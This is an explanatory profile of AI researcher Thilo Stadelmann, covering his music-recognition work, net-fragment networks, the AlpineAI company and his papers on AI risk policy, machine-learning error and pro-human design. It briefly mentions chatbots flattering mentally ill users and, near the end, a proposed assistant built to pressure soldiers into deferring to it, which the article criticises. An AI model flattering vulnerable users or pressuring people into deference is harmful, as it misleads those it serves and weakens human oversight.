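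The first version scored 16% on computer-generated pages. The team then varied the training images more, added scanned pages to them, adjusted the settings and trained for longer. The revised version scored 73% on a test set that Stadelmann describes as more realistic and more difficult. Because the tests differed, these scores are not an exact measure of progress. A better comparison is a benchmark by outside researchers, on which the best known result rose from 24.8% to 47.5%. That is nearly double, but well short of the project's aim of improving accuracy by an order of magnitude.

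Stadelmann's slides cite a 2018 paper for these figures, so the gains predate the CAI. None of the listed changes is a new network design, which fits one of the lessons he gave his PwC audience, that data deserve more attention than models and take much longer to collect than people expect.

A follow-up project, RealScore, continued at the centre and dealt with the sheet music musicians actually use. A network trained on clean pages performs worse on creased, dirty or poorly scanned ones. The researchers addressed this with domain adaptation, training the network to represent a symbol the same way whether the page was clean or worn, so that what it had learned from labelled synthetic pages would carry over to real ones. The team published its work on real-world scores in 2024, with Tuggener as first author. The group still works on documents, and in June 2026 a journal accepted a paper led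 by Meyer on document recognition.

### Net fragments: a different kind of neural network

In 2022 the CAI held an expert panel on whether the current approach to AI was a dead end. ChatGPT came out that November, and Stadelmann wrote in the annual report that it marked a "usefulness singularity", because laypeople could for the first time use a single AI system for many purposes. He called this a practical revolution rather than a scientific one. His group has kept working with conventional networks while looking for an alternative.

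The alternative comes from Christoph von der Malsburg, a neuroscientist at the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies and visiting professor at the CAI, who has developed the underlying theory over several decades. In 2022 he, Stadelmann and Grewe set it out in *A Theory of Natural Intelligence*. They argue that animals and people learn from far fewer examples than artificial networks do because the natural world is highly regular and the brain has a matching regularity, in the form of small patterns of connected neurons that they call net fragments. A brain that composes what it perceives from these fragments has far fewer possibilities to consider, so it needs less experience to choose between them.

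The 2022 paper is a theoretical argument based on existing literature. Sager, Grewe and colleagues (2024) turned part of it into a working program in *The Cooperative Network Architecture*, which has five authors, including Stadelmann and von der Malsburg. The journal *Neural Computation* published it in 2026 and put it on the cover.

The program works on an image in two stages. In the first, fixed filters look for simple features at each position and switch a neuron on where they find one. The second stage has its own neurons, which are also either on or off. Each receives signals from nearby first-stage neurons and from its neighbours in the second stage. Its total support at step *t* is

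support(t) = Σ f·x + Σ w·y(t−1)

Here x is 1 for each first-stage neuron that is on and 0 for the others, y gives the neighbours' states one step earlier in the same way, and f and w are the connection strengths. Each value of w lies between 0 and 1, so neighbours can help activate a neuron but never directly suppress it.

A net fragment consists of a neuron and the active neighbours that support it. Its connections form through Hebbian learning, which strengthens links between neurons that tend to be active together and doesn't require labelled images. A neuron can belong to several fragments, and this overlap lets fragments that fit together join into a larger "net" that covers a whole object.

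The program selects neurons with a test that gets stricter at every step. It scales each neuron's support to a value between 0 and 1, raises it to the power 1.2 + 0.2t, where t is the step number, and switches the neuron off if the result is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, two neurons with scaled support of 0.9 and 0.6 would start with values of 0.88 and 0.54, and both would stay on. Ten steps later, with the same support, their values would be 0.71 and 0.20, and only the first would stay on. In practice the weaker neuron switches off sooner, and its neighbours then lose its support, so a badly connected group can switch off in a chain reaction.

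This is how the network can clean up an image. A speck of noise may switch on a neuron, but few neighbours support it, so it soon switches off. Where part of a line is missing, the neurons in the gap get little input from the image, but those on both sides can support them strongly enough to fill the gap. The same feature, such as a short stroke, occurs in many shapes, so the program provides several alternative neurons for it. Otherwise one neuron would have to average over them all, and its connections would become blurred.

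Sager and colleagues tested the program on a simple vision task. They report that it learned its fragments without supervision, combined them to represent patterns that were not in its training data, completed incomplete figures, and was robust to noise. These results support one part of the 2022 theory, that fragments learned from regularities in the input can be reused for new patterns.

The more ambitious part of the theory remains open. It needs several areas working together to recognise an object whatever its position, size or angle, and the program models only one. Sager and colleagues describe their work as groundwork for this and leave object recognition to future research. Their network repairs simple figures, but they have not yet shown that it can handle cluttered photographs or language, or that it would still work at the size of today's large models. When ZHAW announced the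 journal cover, it wrote that the approach could be "orders of magnitude" more efficient in its use of data and energy, which is a hope about future systems. To test it, researchers would have to train a much larger version and a conventional network on the same difficult task and compare how many examples and how much electricity each needed.

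## Company, affiliations and writing on AI risk (2023–2026)

Since July 2023, Stadelmann has sat on the board of AlpineAI, a company in Davos that sells organisations SwissGPT, an assistant similar to ChatGPT. He founded it with five others, and ZHAW called it the first spin-off of the Centre for AI. ZHAW introduced the founders' backgrounds in its announcement, and Kaufmann, the chief executive, later listed their roles at the launch:

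| Founder | Background in 2023 | Role at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal Kaufmann | Neuroscientist, president of the Mindfire Group | Chief executive, board member |
| Thilo Stadelmann | Director of the Centre for AI | Board member |
| Benjamin Grewe | Professor at the University of Zurich, researcher at ETH Zurich | Lead scientist |
| Marcel Blattner | Machine learning specialist | Chief technology officer |
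| Daniela Suter | Chief executive of Gen Suisse | Chief operating officer |
| Martin Wyss | Founder of several technology companies | Chief product officer |

AlpineAI presented SwissGPT to the press on 21 August 2023. Swissinfo's *Start-up launches text generator SwissGPT* reported that it was aimed at companies that wanted to use language models on confidential data. At first, AlpineAI would give customers access to models such as ChatGPT and anonymise their requests. SwissGPT itself would run in Switzerland and draw on a company's internal data. ZHAW hoped this would lead to a "completely Swiss offering", but according to ZHAW's *A historic collaboration*, SwissGPT's language model was based on Falcon, from Abu Dhabi. The Swiss contribution was the hosting, the data protection and the software around the model. At the launch, Stadelmann repeated his view that language models were a practical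 advance rather than a scientific one.

By 2026 the company was concentrating on customers with strict security needs. AlpineAI's job advert *Senior New Business & Sales Representative*, for a post starting in May, lists governments, healthcare providers and essential services as clients. The company profile *AlpineAI AG*, from swiss made software, describes a platform that uses open-source AI and runs only in certified Swiss data centres. On 22 April, the law firm Kellerhals Carrard announced that AlpineAI had closed its seed round, an early sale of shares to investors, led by Swiss KMU Partners. The money is for product development, growth in Switzerland and preparations to expand in Europe. The announcement does not give the amount.

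Kaufmann chairs the board, and Stadelmann, Blattner and Sophie Hundertmark are also members, according to OnlineInfo.ch's *AlpineAI AG*, a copy of commercial register data from June 2026. The company's registered purpose commits it to developing software in keeping with human dignity.

Stadelmann has also been a paid keynote speaker with Premium Speakers Agency since May 2023. Readers may want to weigh both interests when reading his work on policy. He has recommended that governments support domestic and open-source AI through their purchasing, and AlpineAI sells Swiss-hosted AI to public bodies. This overlap does not show that the company shaped his views, and he co-authored a paper on measuring bias in face recognition in 2020, three years before AlpineAI existed.

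### Affiliations and awards

According to his CV at ZHAW, Stadelmann co-founded the Swiss Centre for Responsible AI, a "think-and-do-tank". He is a fellow of the European Centre for Living Technology in Venice, which studies technology with lifelike properties, such as adaptation and self-organisation. He also belongs to CAIRNE, a confederation of laboratories that promotes AI research in Europe, and sits on the scientific council of the Israeli Association for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. He is a senior member of IEEE, the international engineering association, which gives this membership grade to experienced professionals.

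ZHAW gave him its "Best Teaching – Best Practices" award in 2019. In 2025 he and his co-authors won the prize for best scientific full paper at the Swiss Conference on Data Science, for a method of analysing CT scans with little training data. The conference grew out of the Datalab's workshops, and he had helped to build its community.

### A verdict on ten risks

Stadelmann's main statement on policy is *Evidence-based AI risk assessment for public policy* (Stadelmann, 2025), a short invited article in the public administration journal *Public Money & Management*. It appeared online in 2025 and in print in January 2026. Stadelmann argued that almost everyone who discusses AI's risks reasons from hopes or fears rather than from what the technology is. He traced warnings of human extinction to a group of futurist philosophies, including transhumanism, and added that technology companies had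 profited from the alarm.

As an alternative, he took a list of ten risks from the trade publication *AI Magazine* and assessed each one assuming that AI is a "normal technology". The phrase comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its effects to take decades to unfold.

| Risk | Stadelmann's verdict in 2025 | What governments should do |
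|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Purely hypothetical, with no plausible path to superintelligence | Keep it out of current policy |
| Dependence | Major: people give up decisions, skills and personal growth | Educate, and regulate economic and political effects |
| Power monopoly | Much potential for harm | Regulate and tax business models, secure a choice of suppliers |
| Ethical dilemmas | Numerous, such as chatbots that flatter mentally ill users | Fund and require "prohuman" design |
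| Misinformation | AI content is already unrecognisable, but people will adapt | Little beyond prosecuting crimes |
| Job displacement | Manageable for society, though individuals' work will change | Educate, and counter unwarranted fears |
| Security threats | An arms race, "reasonably balanced" for now | Support security institutions without drifting into surveillance |
| Data privacy | EU rules are adequate in principle, but industry resists them | Reconsider what counts as fair use |
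| Lack of transparency | Remedies exist where people need explanations | Set rules by context, fund research |
| Bias | Well understood, with technical and legal remedies | Apply them properly |

He therefore recommended that governments teach people what AI is and isn't, regulate business models so that countries keep a choice of suppliers, and fund AI that needs less data and energy than today's language models. Research like his group's work on net fragments would benefit from such funding.

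The article is less evidence-based than its title suggests. It contains no new data or estimates of likelihood, and it openly presents some of its conclusions as assumptions. On misinformation, Stadelmann suggests that people dislike being fooled and will shift their trust to smaller, more personal circles. He may be right, but he cites no study, and friends are little help in judging a report from another country. He asks those who predict catastrophe for much stronger evidence than he offers himself. He also traces their predictions to a worldview, which does not show that the predictions are wrong.

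The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats missing evidence differently from Stadelmann. The experts disagree on how likely people are to lose control of AI. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may prove unnecessary, while waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. Stadelmann would monitor long-term risks but ignore them in practice while they appear hypothetical. This works if danger builds up slowly and visibly. But he does not specify what evidence should change a government's mind, so the monitoring has no clear purpose. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, on whom he relies, recommend making society more resilient to catastrophes.

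AI has also advanced considerably since he wrote the article. He held that AI automates tasks, not jobs, and "cannot even come close" to handling the "glue" between tasks. By late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such tasks involve a good deal of glue, though they are still not whole jobs. Models have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so his view of a balanced arms race may no longer hold. They also do a growing share of the research behind new AI. These advances don't prove that superintelligence is coming, but they make it harder to maintain that no plausible path exists.

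### Errors that people do not expect

Stadelmann next wrote about people, above all soldiers, who have to rely on AI for decisions in which a mistake cannot be undone. He wrote *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (2026) with Philipp Merkt, who works on crisis response and resilience at Fresenius University of Applied Sciences in Germany, and Kasey Barr of Reichman University in Israel. They argue that AI systems make different errors from people because they work differently, and that anyone who uses them for such decisions needs to understand why.

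Machine learning adjusts a mathematical function until it fits a set of examples. A trained classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of an answer y given the input x, and typically returns the most probable answer. The paper gives the example of a curve fitted to 11 slightly inaccurate points from y = x². The fitted curve stays close to the true one where the points are dense and strays from it in the gaps, but it gives a value everywhere. A model likewise returns an answer for inputs unlike anything in its training data, often with no sign that the answer is less reliable.

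Small error rates also add up. Suppose a program for industrial inspection is right on 95% of images, and one item takes 30 images. The chance of at least one error per item is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 78.5%

Stadelmann and his co-authors conclude that every use of the program should be expected to produce a wrong overall result. This goes too far, since by their own figures about one item in five would come out right. The formula also assumes that errors on different images are independent, although images of one item may share lighting or material. Still, the example shows how demanding such work is, because under the same assumptions the program would have to be right on about 99.83% of images to get 95% of items right.

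Their example from language models is a riddle in which the surgeon is explicitly described as the boy's father. A "reasoning" model answered that the surgeon was his mother, which is the solution to a well-known version that tests assumptions about gender. The model had evidently followed the familiar pattern instead of the question.

A single wrong answer shows that such errors happen but not how often, and models have improved quickly. The paper's comparison of AI with a DJ, who can remix recordings but never arrive at a new genre, has aged badly because AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. A separate program has verified some of their proofs line by line, which shows that a system that can err at any step can still deliver reliable results if something else catches its mistakes. A commander choosing a target has no such check, so the paper's argument is strongest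 in the military setting it concentrates on.

In one of its hypothetical cases, a system recommends a target because the site resembles places that hostile forces used in earlier conflicts, but civilians now use it for logistics. The pattern is real but out of date, and an operator who knows how the system learned is more likely to question the recommendation.

Scepticism is not enough, however, because people who only approve a machine's suggestions get bored and stop checking them. Stadelmann and colleagues therefore propose "co-learning", in which people and machine adapt to each other. A military team would rehearse a task, such as identifying a missing soldier under time pressure, while cameras and radios recorded it. Engineers would use the recordings to adjust the AI system to the team, and the team would learn when to distrust the system. The idea comes from a European research project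 on running critical infrastructure networks.

The paper also offers five principles under the acronym GUARD: governance, upholding human dignity, anticipating error, retaining human agency and documenting accountability. In practice, someone would have clear authority to stop the system. For the most serious decisions, the operator would write down a reason beyond the machine's output, and a cross-check or second reviewer would test the recommendation.

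These are proposals, and the paper includes no trial of co-learning. It lists as unsolved the problem of building AI that keeps learning in use without forgetting and gives meaningful estimates of its own confidence. The paper acknowledges that human oversight can make results worse, for instance by causing delays or overriding correct advice. One of its more speculative ideas is a team's AI assistant that might "disintegrate if ignored too often", so that soldiers would be more inclined to follow its ethical advice. This works against the paper's aim, because it would pressure people to defer to a system they are supposed to question.

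### Pro-human AI design

Stadelmann proposes countering dependence on everyday AI by designing products differently, an idea he introduced in *Pro-human AI design*, a December 2025 post on his blog. He wrote that someone who asks a chatbot for a finished text learns less and skips the detours that might have shown they were working on the wrong problem. A better tool would first ask a few questions to get the person thinking.

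*Pro-Human AI Design* turns this into a three-step method in which designers identify what makes people human, examine how a particular AI system affects it, and change the system to reduce any harm. Stadelmann, Heitz and von Wartburg-Kottler wrote the paper with Andrea Luca Schärer for a conference in Dornbirn, Austria, in May 2026. It draws on humanities literature to derive a "Human Core" of five characteristics: connectedness, freedom, agency, embodiment and the search for meaning.

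The test case is the report a psychiatrist writes after seeing a patient. Rebekka von Wartburg-Kottler, a master's student in Stadelmann's group, worked it out in her project thesis, *Pro-human AI System Design*. In the ordinary version, an AI system records and transcribes the conversation and generates a report, which the psychiatrist checks. She argues that writing is part of the treatment, because while writing, the psychiatrist recalls the patient, weighs impressions and decides what to leave open. A psychiatrist who only corrects drafts may lose practice in this. In her alternative, the psychiatrist types keywords and the system suggests how to complete the text, much as programming tools suggest code. The psychiatrist accepts, changes or rejects each suggestion. The system can still fill in routine facts such as medication and family history.

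AlpineAI supplied SwissGPT for the study. The company's entry in the commercial register also lists an authorised signatory with the same name as the paper's fourth author, Andrea Luca Schärer.

The redesign is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Von Wartburg-Kottler states that she did not measure the effects she describes, and that users might come to accept suggestions without thinking. Her design also keeps the recording, which may make patients less open. The obvious next step is the study she proposes, which would compare the two versions. It should also measure psychiatrists' time with patients, because if automatic reports increase that time, they might help the relationship more than writing does.

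*Relationship-Centered Care* (Shivam and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader standard for such a study. It argues that AI in mental health care should strengthen patients' ties with therapists, family and peers, whereas the reporting case focuses on the psychiatrist's side.

The list of human characteristics is less settled than the term "Human Core" suggests. The thesis has six, including ethical responsiveness, which the conference paper does not list separately. Stadelmann and his co-authors also go too far in calling the question of how to build AI that preserves people's humanity "largely unanswered". *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) had already compiled 26 attributes of human-centred AI, among them autonomy and human values. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, lists five "pillars" in *Preserving What Makes Us Deeply Human in the Age of AI*,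 starting with human relationships. Stadelmann and his co-authors are more distinctive in trying to turn such a list into changes to a particular product. Their paper also outlines a path towards a benchmark for comparing systems, which would require agreement on what to measure.

Stadelmann leads COMPASS ("Co-creating Meaningful, Positive Scenarios for Swiss Society with AI"), a ZHAW project that applies his interest in a good future with AI to society as a whole. It was still under way in 2026. He had already published his own scenario, *AI in 2035*. According to ZHAW's *Pro-human AI Design explained*, it assumes that pro-human systems will arrive within ten years and artificial general intelligence will not. A scenario can reasonably make such an assumption, but given how fast AI has advanced since then, Swiss planners would also need one in which the assumption proves wrong.
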